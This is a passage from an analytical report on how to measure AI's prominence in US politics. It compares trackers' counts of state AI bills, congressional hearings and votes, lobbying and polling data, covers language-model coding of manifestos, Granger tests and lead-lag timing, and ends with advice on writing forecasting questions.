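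Analysts also have to decide whether to count all bills that mention AI or only those mainly about it. On Congress.gov, the public database of federal legislation, searching the full text of bills for "artificial intelligence" returns many more results than searching only their titles. Stanford HAI counts the federal Take It Down Act of 2025 as an AI law because it covers AI-generated images, but its subject is the publication of intimate images without consent. The most contested federal AI proposal of 2025, the limit on state AI laws, was a provision in a budget bill. A title search would have missed it, and a full-text search would have given it the same weight as a bill that mentions AI once in a list of research topics.

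### Eight figures for the same year

MultiState, a firm that monitors state legislation, counts all bills related to AI in its *2025 State of State AI Policy*. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) covers only bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. Transparency Coalition (2025), an advocacy group, published its count in late October. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) gives round figures for the whole year.

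The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which serves state lawmakers and their staff, appears in the table three times because other organisations quote different totals from it. The quoted totals are in Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026), IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026), and Citizen Portal's *NCSL policy associate briefs Arizona committee on surge of state AI laws*.

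| Source | What it covers | Bills in 2025 | Laws in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | All bills related to AI | 1,208 | 144 |
| NCSL, in Citizen Portal | All AI bills | Over 1,200 | Measures in about 45 states |
| NCSL, in Free State Foundation | All AI bills | Over 1,000 | – |
| Jamison and Palacios Figueroa | AI-related bills | Over 1,000 | About 100, in 38 states |
| Transparency Coalition | AI-related bills, to late October | Nearly 600 | 73, in 27 states |
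| NCSL, in IAPP | Bills aimed at the private sector | 589 | – |
| Future of Privacy Forum | Bills that could affect private AI development and use | 210 | 20 |
| Stanford HAI | Laws whose final text includes "artificial intelligence" | – | 150 |

Much of the variation in bill counts comes from differences in scope. The Future of Privacy Forum deliberately excludes hundreds of bills that do not concern industry. But NCSL's count of private-sector bills is nearly three times the Forum's, so two trackers can describe their scope similarly and still include different bills.

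Whether a law is counted as an AI law can depend on its wording. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes a California bill that would stop employers from relying solely on an "automated decision system" to discipline or dismiss workers. Stanford HAI would count it only if the governor signed it and its text included the phrase "artificial intelligence", perhaps in a definition. This rule makes the count easy to repeat, but Stanford HAI acknowledges that the count probably captures only part of state policy.

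Trackers also stop counting at different times. Institute for Family Studies (2026) quotes an earlier MultiState tally for 2025 that had 72 fewer bills and 8 fewer laws than the one in the table. Trackers also differ in the legal status of the measures they count. The Future of Privacy Forum's 20 laws include "enrolled" bills, which have passed both chambers but may still await a signature. NCSL's figure of about 45 states covers states that adopted or enacted measures, so it may include resolutions, which legislatures can adopt without making law. That would help explain why it is higher than the 38 states in Jamison and Palacios Figueroa's article.

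Counts of bill numbers can include the same proposal twice, because lawmakers often introduce companion bills, which put one text in both chambers so that both can work on it at once. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which follows selected topics in five states, lists one law, New York's RAISE Act, under both an Assembly number and a Senate number.

The trackers report different levels of activity, but all show a steep rise after 2023. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* gives the firm's 2023 figure, and Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gives the earlier counts of laws.

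| Series | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills (MultiState) | Under 200 | 634 | 1,208 |
| Private-sector bills (NCSL) | 86 | – | 589 |
| Laws (MultiState) | – | 99 | 144 |
| Laws (Stanford HAI) | 49 | 131 | 150 |

Between 2023 and 2025, MultiState's count of bills grew more than sixfold and NCSL's private-sector count nearly sevenfold. The two organisations use different definitions, so such similar growth is unlikely to be a coincidence. Counts of laws agree less well, with MultiState's rising by 45 percent from 2024 to 2025 and Stanford HAI's by 15 percent. The Stanford figures come from two editions of its report, so a revision to the 2024 number could account for some of the gap.

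The number of bills grew faster than the number of laws, and MultiState's figures imply that the share enacted fell from about 16 to 12 percent. People who want federal rules to replace state ones tend to cite the number of bills. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited 1,200 bills when he warned that fifty states were going in fifty directions. The Institute for Family Studies, which disputes the administration's case, responded by citing the much smaller number of laws.

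### The legislative calendar

Most state legislative sessions open in January, and lawmakers file many of their bills in the first weeks. In 2026, the reported number of state AI bills rose from 150 in mid-January to at least 240 by February 1 and over 800 by March 20. Continuing at the average pace up to March 20 would have produced about 3,700 bills by the end of the year. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), published as most legislatures were finishing, puts the total at more than 1,500, in 45 states. These figures come from different trackers, so the exact pace is uncertain, but projecting a March total forward could greatly overstate the number of bills for the year.

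Bills carried over from the previous year also complicate the totals. According to MultiState, most states run two-year sessions that begin in odd-numbered years, so a bill from 2025 could still pass in 2026 without being reintroduced. IAPP notes that many such bills were pending in addition to the 240 new ones. A tracker that counts every bill under consideration in 2026 will report a higher total than one that counts only new bills, and adding that higher total to the 2025 figure would count the carried-over bills twice.

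Lawmakers introduced AI bills in all 50 states in 2025 and in 45 states in 2026. The drop is no sign that interest narrowed, because four of the five missing states (Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota) hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) reports that 29 states had enacted AI legislation by mid-year and suggests that federal pressure may have held the number down. But Texas, which passed 12 AI laws in 2025, and Montana, which passed at least one, had no regular session in 2026, so they could hardly have added to the number regardless of federal pressure.

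A mid-year tally also misses California, which enacted 20 AI laws in 2025, more than any other state. According to Tobey and colleagues, Governor Gavin Newsom had signed several of the session's AI bills by mid-September 2026, and others still awaited his signature or veto.

Bills that have not become law expire at the end of each two-year Congress, so the number of pending federal AI bills will drop to zero in January 2027. Sponsors will reintroduce many of them within a few weeks, and monthly introductions will spike even if members are no more interested in AI than they were in December. Comparing the first six months of 2027 with the first six months of 2025, when the previous Congress began, would avoid this problem.

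Bill counts also don't measure what the bills would do. Engine, which advocates for startups, found that lawmakers moved away from broad AI laws in 2026 and toward narrower rules for particular products, such as chatbots. The total number of bills rose while many of the proposals became less ambitious. Montana's 2025 "right to compute" law, which limits the government's power to restrict the use of computing resources, counts the same as a law that restricts AI companies.

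### Hearings, speeches and laws in Congress

A member of Congress can introduce any number of bills, but committees have limited time for hearings. Hearings are therefore better evidence than bills of what the majority party's committee chairs consider worth their time. Stanford HAI counted 5 witnesses at congressional hearings related to AI in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025.

The number of AI witnesses has increased twentyfold since 2017 but fallen 22 percent since 2023, so the reported trend depends on the starting year. In the two years after 2023, the number of state AI bills grew more than sixfold. Committees probably reached the limit of the time they would give AI soon after ChatGPT made it prominent, whereas nothing limited the number of bills. Witness counts are also a noisy measure, because one hearing with eight witnesses counts as much as four hearings with two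 each.

Floor speeches appear in the *Congressional Record*, the official account of proceedings, which anyone can search by keyword. Members can also insert remarks they never delivered. As with news stories, analysts should use the share of speeches that mention AI and read a sample of them, because "AI" can also mean avian influenza in farm policy.

Federal laws on AI are rare. Stanford HAI counts 25 from 2016 to 2025, compared with 150 state laws in 2025 alone, though 25 is the most of any G20 country. It warns that its totals may understate activity because it counts a large law with several AI provisions only once. This affects the federal count because Congress often puts AI provisions into the annual defence bill instead of passing them separately.

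### The Senate vote on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 to pass a budget bill that would have kept states from enforcing their own AI laws. That vote is almost useless for measuring AI's prominence, because members were also deciding on taxes, Medicaid and much else. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known the AI provision was in it. The Senate's 99-to-1 vote on July 1 was only about whether to remove that provision.

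The roll call shows which side each voting senator took, which no count of documents could show. A count of bills adds together proposals with opposite aims. AgentScout's *Global AI Regulation Tracker* lists a bill in Congress that would set uniform national AI standards, and that bill would raise the total by one, as would a bill to protect stricter state laws. The vote also required Republican senators to reject something their own party had put into its main bill of the year, which is harder politically than introducing a bill.

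Still, senators agreed less than the margin suggests. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed the limit, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed and defeat was certain. Once a result is clear, senators have little to lose by joining the majority. The vote is strong evidence that almost no senator wanted to be on record defending the provision, but it does not show that 99 senators cared much about AI. Supporters also kept trying to limit state AI laws after the vote. In December 2025, as Tech Policy Press recounts, President Trump ordered that a task force be created to challenge those laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to explore withholding broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws.

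Recorded votes on AI alone are too rare to show change from month to month, so they are more useful for checking how to interpret other measures.

### What congressional staff thought in April 2026

In the April 2026 Punchbowl News survey described earlier, only 6 percent of senior congressional staff put AI or data centers among voters' top three issues. More chose energy, at 14 percent overall and 19 percent among Republicans, and some of those staffers may have been thinking of electricity bills near data centers.

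The published slide gives no sample size. If 100 staffers answered, the margin of error on the 6 percent would be almost 5 points. At least one other figure on the slide must be wrong, because it shows 9 percent of all staffers choosing crime but only 2 percent of Democrats and 6 percent of Republicans.

Even with these flaws, the result helps to interpret the legislative counts. Congress heard from 102 witnesses on AI in 2025, yet a few months later hardly any senior staff expected AI to be a leading concern for voters. Much of the activity must therefore have had other motives, such as national security, members' own interests or pressure from companies. National security and defence accounted for 74 of the witnesses from 2017 to 2025, second only to general AI governance with 113.

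### Coding documents by topic

The Comparative Agendas Project codes documents by topic so that researchers can measure what share of the agenda a subject takes up, which keyword counts don't show. It grew out of the Policy Agendas Project, the American group that recoded Gallup's most-important-problem answers, and applies a common set of topics to many countries. Coders read a description of each bill, hearing or law and assign it to one subtopic within one of about 20 major topics, such as health, defence or technology. When the list of topics changes, the project recodes older documents to keep the series consistent.

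Because each document has only one code, the topics' shares add up to 100 percent, so one topic's share can rise only if another's falls.

Topic codes work less well for AI, which has no major topic of its own and cuts across the others. A bill on AI in hiring would probably go under labour, one on AI in medical decisions under health, and one on chip exports under trade. The technology topic would capture only part of the activity, and its share could stay flat while AI spread through every other topic. Combining topic codes with keyword searches would help. An analyst could search for documents that mention AI, then use the topic codes to see which policy areas they belong to and what share of each area they make up.

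### Asking a language model to read the text

Hand coding is slow, and researchers have begun to test whether language models can estimate how much weight a party gives each issue. Benoit and Laver gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, 246 party manifestos from 21 European countries, in 22 languages. The model read each one whole and judged the importance of six issues: the economy, social policy, immigration, the European Union, the environment and decentralisation. It did so in four ways:

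- It scored each issue from 0 to 10.
- It ranked the issues.
- It divided a fixed budget among them, so that the shares added up to one.
- It chose the more important issue in every possible pair.

The researchers also added a seventh issue that no manifesto was likely to mention, defence against asteroids, to check that the model relied on the text and not on its general knowledge of what matters. The model gave asteroids a score of zero throughout.

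The benchmark came from surveys in which political scientists rated how important each issue was to each party. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model's scores tracked the experts' ratings perfectly. Across the six issues, the average correlation was 0.48 for the budget method, 0.45 for the ranking, 0.43 for the 0-to-10 scores and 0.27 for the pairs. The experts could rate every issue as highly important, so Benoit and Laver rescaled their ratings to add up to one as well. For the 72 manifestos with ratings on all six issues, the budget method's average correlation rose to 0.63, with individual issues ranging from 0.24 for social policy to 0.81 for the environment.

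This is a moderate success compared with an earlier study of parties' *positions*, in which Benoit, Laver and three colleagues found correlations of about 0.90 on five of the six issues. Parties state their positions openly but have reasons to blur their priorities, since a voter who cares most about schools may not want to read that taxes come first. Both the model and the Manifesto Project, whose human coders classify manifestos sentence by sentence, gave the economy and social policy more weight than the experts did, probably because manifestos discuss these subjects at length whatever the party's real priorities.

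Benoit and Laver conclude that the model performs about as well as the human coders. Their evidence is doubtful, because the paper reports the same correlations for the model and the human coders, to two decimal places, on all six issues. That looks like a copying error, and the comparison needs checking before anyone relies on it.

The poor result for pairs does not necessarily apply to the paired comparisons that pollsters use. A model that judges one manifesto gives a single answer for each pair, so an issue with a weight of 0.20 beats one with 0.19 as decisively as an issue with 0.40 beats one with 0.01. In a survey, thousands of people judge the pairs, so two issues of nearly equal importance will each win about half the time.

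None of the six issues was AI, and the newest expert ratings date from 2019, before ChatGPT. The method could still work for AI in American party platforms or floor speeches. Researchers would have to fix the list of issues in advance, because the shares depend on which issues are listed. They could also adapt the asteroid check by giving the model platforms from the 1990s, which should score close to zero on AI. A high score would mean that the model's output reflected its training instead of the text.

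### The change from "AI" to "Super Intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which tells federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". According to the law firm Wiley's summary, *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, the order covers letters, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory material from then on. Existing laws, regulations and contracts keep the old term, and for now the new one has the same legal definition.

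A keyword search for "AI" misses documents that use only "SI" for the same technology. Suppose an agency publishes 100 documents a month about the technology, and all of them used "AI" before the order. Afterwards, 60 use only "SI", 15 use only "AI" and 25 use both. A search for "AI" now finds 40 documents, an apparent fall of 60 percent. A search for "SI" finds 85, and adding the two results gives 125 because 25 documents are counted twice. A search for documents that contain either term gives the correct total of 100.

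Federal agencies are mixing the terms "Super Intelligence" and "AI". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes a State Department page that calls a supply-chain agreement the department's main effort on Super Intelligence and then uses "AI" four times. An Energy Department announcement about Super Intelligence lists 12 research projects, half of which have "AI" in their names.

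Adding the new term to a search can also bring in unrelated results, because "superintelligence" already had a meaning. The AI industry uses it for a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities, which Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to ban. The order spells its term as two words and the industry generally uses one, but spelling does not reliably separate the two meanings, since Giella's headline uses one word for Trump's term. The abbreviation "SI" is worse, because it also stands for the international system of units, which appears throughout technical documents. Analysts will have to read samples to find out how many results are about something else.

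Counts of executive-branch documents are the most vulnerable to changes in wording. Stanford HAI recorded 58 federal regulations related to AI in 2025, 28 of them from the Executive Office of the President. If it finds these by searching for the phrase "artificial intelligence", its 2026 count could fall if agencies use other terms, even if they issue more AI-related regulations.

The new term should affect state counts less for now, at least in California, where Newsom ordered agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Congress may or may not adopt it. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that Trump's science adviser had 60 days, until late November, to propose a legal definition of the term and possible changes to existing laws. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has said that Congress will not adopt "SI" except for systems that come close to real superintelligence.

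The term may also become partisan. Trump has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" the enemy. If Republican members of Congress adopt his term and Democrats do not, a search of floor speeches for "AI" will make Republicans seem to be losing interest in the subject, even if they are talking about it more.

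## Which indicators move first

A leading indicator tends to move before the other series, which gives forecasters early warning, and a lagging indicator tends to move after them. One series can also seem to lead another because its numbers are published sooner, it picks up smaller changes, or the same event affects it faster. Lobbying on AI roughly doubled in 2023, about three years before data centers became a common subject of campaign advertisements. Lobbying therefore looks like a leading indicator, but the gap could have one of these other causes.

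### Real lags and publication delays

If voters start to worry about AI in March and lawmakers respond with bills in June, the real lag is three months. Publication delay, the time between an event and the release of data on it, is not evidence of who acted first. The delays below are approximate.

| Source | Time from event to public figure |
|---|---|
| Google Trends | Hours on the website, about two days through the API |
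| News archives | Usually less than a day |
| Gallup's most-important-problem question | One to three weeks after interviewing ends, and interviewing itself can take nearly three weeks |
| Bill databases | A day or so for a federal bill's number, several days for its text, and weeks or months for a tracker's national total |
| Advertisement trackers | Days for subscribers, often weeks for the public |
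| Super PAC spending for or against a candidate | One or two days above the reporting threshold |
| Super PAC donors | From about a week to 15 weeks in an election year, and up to seven months in other years |
| Quarterly lobbying reports | 20 to 111 days |

The delay for lobbying varies because each report covers three months. The report due on July 20 covers April 1 through June 30, so the public may wait from 20 to 110 days to learn of a lobbyist's work. Super PAC donors can go undisclosed even longer. In years without a federal election, super PACs that do not file monthly file only two reports. One on that schedule that started in August 2025, as Leading the Future did, had until January 31, 2026, to name its first donors.

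An analyst who wants to know who acted first should date each figure by when the activity took place. On a chart arranged by release date, lobbying would appear up to nearly four months late, and could seem to follow a change in public opinion that it preceded. A forecaster has a different problem, because a lead is useful only if the earlier number comes out in time:

warning time = real lead − delay of the leading series + delay of the lagging series

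Suppose companies hire lobbyists in early January, and the share of Americans who name AI as the top problem rises in Gallup's April poll. The hiring comes about three months before the poll, but a forecaster gets only about ten days of warning, because the lobbying reports come out around April 20 and Gallup's figure around the end of April. New registrations would give about ten weeks of warning. Lobbyists must register a new client within 45 days, so first-time clients from early January would be visible by late February.

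Testing whether an indicator would have given early warning in the past requires the data that was available at the time. Google rescales its search-interest index with every download, lobbyists amend their reports, and trackers revise their totals, so a 2024 series downloaded today may contain information that nobody had in 2024.

### The Granger test

Researchers who want to know whether one series leads another often use a test that the economist Clive Granger proposed in 1969. The analyst predicts a series, *Y*, from its own past values, and then predicts it again with the past values of another series, *X*, added. If the additional information reduces the errors by more than chance would explain, *X* "Granger-causes" *Y*. With monthly data and one month of history, the equation is:

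*Y*ₜ = *a* + *b* × *Y*ₜ₋₁ + *c* × *X*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ

Here *t* is the month, *a*, *b* and *c* are numbers chosen to fit the data, and *e* is the remaining error. If *c* is zero, knowing last month's *X* does not help predict this month's *Y*. The equation includes last month's *Y* because most political series change slowly, so a month with many hearings tends to follow another. Without that term, almost any two rising series would seem to predict each other.

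The invented figures below cover eight months of news stories on AI and congressional hearings on AI.

| Month | News stories | Hearings | Predicted from past hearings | Predicted from past hearings and past news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 | – | – |
| 2 | 20 | 2 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 60 | 3 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 30 | 6 | 3.8 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 20 | 3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 50 | 2 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| 7 | 70 | 4 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
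| 8 | 30 | 7 | 4.1 | 6.7 |

Past hearings alone predict future hearings poorly, with predictions staying near 4 whatever the actual number. When the analyst adds news, the best-fitting equation is this month's hearings = 0.35 + 0.03 × last month's hearings + 0.089 × last month's stories. For month 8 that gives 0.35 + 0.12 + 6.23, or 6.7, close to the actual 7. Adding news cuts the sum of squared errors from 22.1 to 1.7, an improvement that would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time.

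The analyst then tests whether past hearings help predict news. Adding them to the prediction reduces the squared errors by about a third, but with so few months of data, a reduction at least that large would happen by chance roughly a quarter of the time. In this example, news leads hearings, and there is no good evidence that hearings lead news.

### When a shared cause looks like a lead

Now suppose that serious accidents involving AI happened in months 3, 6 and 7. Reporters covered them within days, while committees took a few weeks to arrange hearings. The accidents caused both the stories and the hearings, and the committees would have acted even without the news coverage. The numbers in the table are unchanged, so the test gives the same result. A Granger test can establish that earlier values of one series help predict another, but not that one caused the other.

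This may not matter to a forecaster as long as accidents keep producing both stories and hearings, but it does when something else raises the news count. If a company releases a popular chatbot in month 9 and the number of stories jumps to 70, the equation will predict about seven hearings, and there may be none. An analyst can guard against this by adding the shared cause to both predictions, if it can be counted. Accidents might be countable, but the general excitement after ChatGPT's release, which probably affected every series on AI, is much harder to put into an equation.

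Sampling error can also produce a false lead, especially in Gallup's small categories. Suppose public concern drives hearings and hearings have no effect on the public. Gallup's measure of concern is noisy, so its last few readings are a poor guide to the true level. The number of recent hearings also reflects the true level, so it helps predict Gallup's next reading. The test would then wrongly show that hearings lead public concern.

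The test also needs a lot of data. EViews' *Granger Causality*, part of the manual for a statistics program, recommends using too many past periods rather than too few, with enough to cover the longest time over which one series could plausibly help predict the other. Most state legislatures introduce the bulk of their bills once a year, so a test involving bills should look back at least 12 months. The equation then has 25 numbers to estimate, 12 for each series and a constant. There are 48 months from December 2022, the first full month after ChatGPT's release, to November 2026, but the first 12 serve only as past values. The remaining 36 are far too few for a trustworthy answer. The monthly count of data center advertisements covers only eight months. For now, anyone ordering the AI indicators has to compare dates by hand.

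### What earlier studies found

Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw began the modern study of this question with a 1972 article. During the 1968 presidential campaign, they asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what they considered the key issues, and compared the answers with the news those voters could see. The correlation between the emphasis of the coverage and the voters' judgements was about 0.97. The study is famous as evidence that the press sets the public's agenda, but it covered only one town, a few weeks and a handful of broad issues. The same correlation would also have appeared if editors had been covering what they knew their readers cared about.

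In 2004 Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner, who founded the Policy Agendas Project, compared Gallup's most-important-problem answers with more than 60,000 congressional hearings on 16 topics from the late 1940s to the late 1990s. The correlation was statistically significant on ten topics and was 0.80 for the economy. Public concern was less closely correlated with laws, reaching significance on seven topics. Concern about the economy also had a correlation of 0.75 with hearings on energy, so Congress may respond to a concern by holding hearings on a different topic. In the same way, concern about electricity bills could lead to hearings on data centers.

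Jones and Baumgartner found no match between congressional hearings and public concern on topics including agriculture, housing, transport, and science and technology. AI policy began as a science and technology subject, which is a reason to expect little connection between hearings on AI and answers to Gallup, at least until voters come to see AI as something else.

Yearly correlations cannot show who moved first. *Gallup's Most Important Problem*, by Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, reports recoded Gallup answers by year or quarter, which is still too coarse to show a lead of a few weeks. Barberá and colleagues found monthly polls too coarse as well, so they used Twitter, where politicians and citizens post every day in the same format.

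*Who Leads?* (Barberá, Casas and colleagues, 2019) draws on about 651,000 tweets that members of Congress sent in 2013 and 2014, tens of millions from four samples of American users, and 273,000 from 36 large news outlets. A computer model sorted the words into topics, of which 46 were political issues. The study then used a vector autoregression, which extends the Granger approach to several groups at once, with seven days of history for each. The table shows the total extra attention from members of Congress, in percentage points, over the 15 days after one group's attention to an issue rose by 10 points for a day.

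| Group whose attention rises | Democrats in Congress | Republicans in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic supporters | About 3 | 2 |
| Republican supporters | 2.5 | About 3 |
| People who follow major news outlets | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Random sample of users | 2 | 1.5 |

The effects in the other direction were smaller. When Republicans in Congress raised their attention by the same amount, their own supporters' attention rose by 1.25 points. When Democrats did so, Republican supporters' attention rose by 0.75 points. Barberá and colleagues conclude that legislators follow the public more than they lead it. Legislators mostly follow their own party's supporters. A 10-point rise among ordinary users is unlikely because they seldom post about politics, while members of Congress make large shifts far more often. In a typical month, more movement could therefore start with politicians than with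 voters, even though a shift of the same size has a bigger effect when it starts with voters.

Changes in the news outlets' coverage predicted later changes in every other group better than changes in those groups predicted later changes in coverage. But the researchers acknowledge that an outside event can affect everyone at once, and such events would produce the same pattern if journalists were the quickest to post.

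Studies of the presidency also give journalists an important role. Edwards and Wood (1999), in *Who Influences Whom?*, followed presidential, congressional and media attention to crime, education, health care, relations with the Soviet Union and the Arab–Israeli conflict. The president mostly reacted to the media and world events, although on domestic issues influence ran both ways and a president could sometimes draw others' attention to a major initiative. A later study, *Time Series Interbranch Dynamics in Agenda-Setting Behavior*, covered 19 topics over a longer period, from 1947 to 2009. It found a single leader on few of them, and that leader was never the president.

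How fast politicians respond depends on the kind of response. *Representation, Agendas and Institutions* (Bevan and Jennings, 2014) found that executive speeches in the United States and Britain tracked the public's priorities more closely than laws and budgets did between 1951 and 2003. A tweet takes even less effort than a speech, so the findings from Twitter probably overstate how quickly members of Congress would respond with hearings or bills. None of these studies included AI, and their newest data are from 2014.

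### When each AI indicator first rose

The table orders the evidence by when the activity took place. A rise counts as clear if it is too large to be sampling error and does not come from a change in what the analyst counted.

| Indicator | First clear rise | Main weakness of the date |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for AI terms | By 2023 | Many people were looking for chatbots, and there is no tested series for political searches |
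| Organisations lobbying on AI | 2023 | Yearly totals, so the month is unknown |
| Witnesses at congressional hearings on AI | 2023 | Yearly totals, and a few large hearings can change them |
| State bills on AI | Early 2024 | MultiState's series starts in 2023 and would miss an earlier rise |
| Super PAC money | August 2025 | A decision by a few donors |
| AI's rank among voters' issues | Year to March 2026 | One pollster with AI messages to promote |
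| Advertisements about data centers | By June 2026 | The monthly series starts in January 2026 |
| Unprompted mentions of AI | Possibly August 2026 | A broad Gallup category, rounded to 1 percent |

The strongest evidence is for lobbying rising before advertising. In two separate counts, the number of organisations lobbying on AI roughly doubled or more in 2023, while NPR's analysis found only a handful of data center advertisements in January 2026. Publication delays are much too short to explain a gap of more than two years.

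Lobbying rose before advertising even when only data centers are counted. This matters because most of the lobbying in 2023 was about AI systems, while the advertisements were about buildings and electricity bills. If these are separate issues, lobbying on one cannot give warning of advertising on the other. The number of lobbyists who named data centers in their reports barely changed from 2020 to 2023, doubled in 2024 and then rose more than two and a half times in 2025. The advertising figures do not cover the 2024 campaign, so there may have been an earlier, smaller wave of advertisements, but it would have to have almost disappeared by January 2026.

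Other parts of the order are less certain. Lobbying and hearings both jumped in 2023, and yearly totals cannot show which rose first. Bills seem to have followed lobbying by a year, but the legislative calendar could account for the whole gap. ChatGPT appeared only about a month before most legislatures met in 2023, when many lawmakers had already planned their bills, and January 2024 was their first chance to start a session with new ones. ChatGPT's release is also the obvious shared cause of all these increases, so the dates do not show that lobbyists prompted the bills.

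Super PAC money has a precise date because it depended on one event, the announcement of Leading the Future. If the founders had announced their plans six months later, the money would have come after the rise in the paired-comparison ranking, although no voter or lawmaker would have acted differently. The timing also depends on the election calendar, since super PACs have little reason to buy many advertisements in an odd-numbered year. Spending was therefore likely to rise in 2026 once the money existed.

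It is plausible that AI rose in voters' rankings before the summer's advertisements, but the evidence comes mainly from Blue Rose. Politico polls also support this, as they found opposition to nearby data centers growing from January to July, but they measured opinion rather than how important people considered the issue. Navigator's list and the autumn ratings from AP-NORC and Reuters/Ipsos can't show when AI rose because they have no earlier readings for comparison.

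Unprompted mentions come last partly because the measure is insensitive to small changes. Suppose that 0.1 percent of Americans named AI in 2022 and that the number doubled every year, about as fast as lobbying grew in 2023. The share would be 0.2 percent in 2023, 0.4 in 2024, 0.8 in 2025 and 1.6 in 2026. Gallup would print an asterisk for the first three years, then 1 percent, then 2. Lobbying and public concern would have grown together, but the published series would show lobbying leading by two years, because lobbying counts have no rounding or sampling error and register a change at once. The polls therefore support the claim that few members of the public would name AI before 2026 better than the claim that the public noticed last.

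The order may also depend on which poll is used. Pew's figure for July 2026 was 2 percent, well above Gallup's for the same month. If Pew had asked the same question every month since 2023, the first clear rise might well have come before August 2026.

### Companies first or the public first

Two accounts of how AI becomes a political issue imply different indicators to watch. On one account, companies and specialists notice a technical subject long before voters do. Lobbyists respond to government activity, as Leech and colleagues found, and often prefer the subject to get little public attention, as Culpepper argued, so most of the early evidence would appear in filings and committee proceedings. Bevan, Jennings and Pickup provide some support for this from British select committees and American congressional hearings. Because committees specialise, they can react to a problem before the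 public does or at the same time, and on most issues their agendas followed the state of the problem.

On the other account, voters are indifferent until something affects them, and then everyone else follows. The fall in economic answers after September 11, 2001, shows how fast a crisis can change what people tell Gallup. No one could have predicted it from that summer's lobbying reports. The Twitter findings also fit this account, since legislators responded to their supporters within days.

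The AI evidence up to November 2026 supports the first account for companies and the second for candidates. Many businesses were lobbying on AI before there was any sign that voters ranked it highly, and their interest in data centers grew while few campaigns mentioned the facilities. Candidates took up the subject later, in the summer of 2026, after voter opposition had grown and local fights had spread. Treating "elites" as one group hides this difference, because a company's government affairs office and a candidate for governor react to different people.

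Growth in lobbying makes Congress more likely to work on a subject, but voters' concern seems to depend much more on whether they encounter it in their own lives, as people near proposed data centers did. AI is only one issue, so this pattern does not show that lobbying causes public concern two or three years later. The cryptocurrency industry's heavy political spending has not made cryptocurrency a leading concern for voters.

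A sudden crisis would reverse the order in which the indicators move. Suppose an AI system caused a serious accident on January 10, 2027, a week after the new Congress convened. Searches and news stories would jump the same day, and members would make speeches and introduce bills within days. Gallup's January poll would show only part of the effect. If half of its interviews took place before the accident, and the share naming AI rose from 1 percent to 10 percent overnight, the poll would show 5 or 6 percent, and the full rise would not appear until February. The first quarterly reports on the lobbying that followed would be due on April 20.

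## Writing forecasting questions about AI's political prominence

Two careful people could agree on every fact about the 2028 campaign and still answer the question "Will AI be a major issue in the 2028 election?" differently, because the question doesn't define "major". They could disagree about the 2026 midterms in the same way. One could point out that 56 percent of voters in NBC's exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, and that campaigns spent $173 million on advertisements about data centers. The other could reply that only 3 percent of voters in the TrueDot survey chose data centers as their most important issue, and that Gallup's technology category never rose above 1 percent that year.

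Forecasters try to prevent such disputes by writing resolution criteria, the rules for deciding the answer, and naming a resolution source, the publication whose figure settles the question. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has run large forecasting tournaments, recommends a "clairvoyance test", which a question passes if someone who could see the future perfectly could answer it without asking what any of its words mean.

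### Rewriting the question step by step

The question is unclear about who has to consider AI a major issue. Voters, candidates, companies and lawmakers gave it different amounts of attention in 2026. American adults are a practical choice because Gallup polls them nearly every month.

The next choice is which poll wording to use, because polls in 2026 put the share of Americans who called AI important anywhere from 1 to 91 percent. Gallup's most-important-problem question is open-ended, so a rise in AI's share could not result from a pollster adding AI to a list of options.

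The criteria should point to Gallup's monthly table *Most Important Problem* and its row "Advancement of computers/technology", because Gallup's name alone doesn't identify which survey is meant. *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), which Gallup released in February 2026, covers a similar question in 107 countries. According to Axios, Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people aged 15 and older in each country between March and October 2025. It has also worked with Telescope, an organisation that backs emerging technology, to survey Gallup's own panel of adults.

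The word "major" also needs a numerical definition. In September 2026, 3 percent of Americans named healthcare and 10 percent named immigration, according to Gallup's table. Yet healthcare ranked near the top of the issues that voters rated in the October poll that Saad describes, so an issue can matter a great deal and still get a small share of these answers. A threshold of 3 percent would require AI to match healthcare, while a threshold of 10 percent would require it to match immigration, which would be much rarer.

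A question about a poll can be ambiguous if it doesn't specify whether the interview date or the publication date counts. In December 2025, traders on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, gave a 12 percent chance that Gallup's figure for technology would reach 2 percent before the end of the year. If Gallup's December poll, conducted from December 1 to 15, had found 2 percent and Gallup had published the figure in January, traders could have argued over whether the interviews or the publication had to fall in 2025. Even "the November poll" can be unclear, since Gallup conducted one 2022 poll from November 9 to December 2, and its table shows no other poll until January. A safe rule is to assign each poll to the year in which its interviews began and allow two months for publication.

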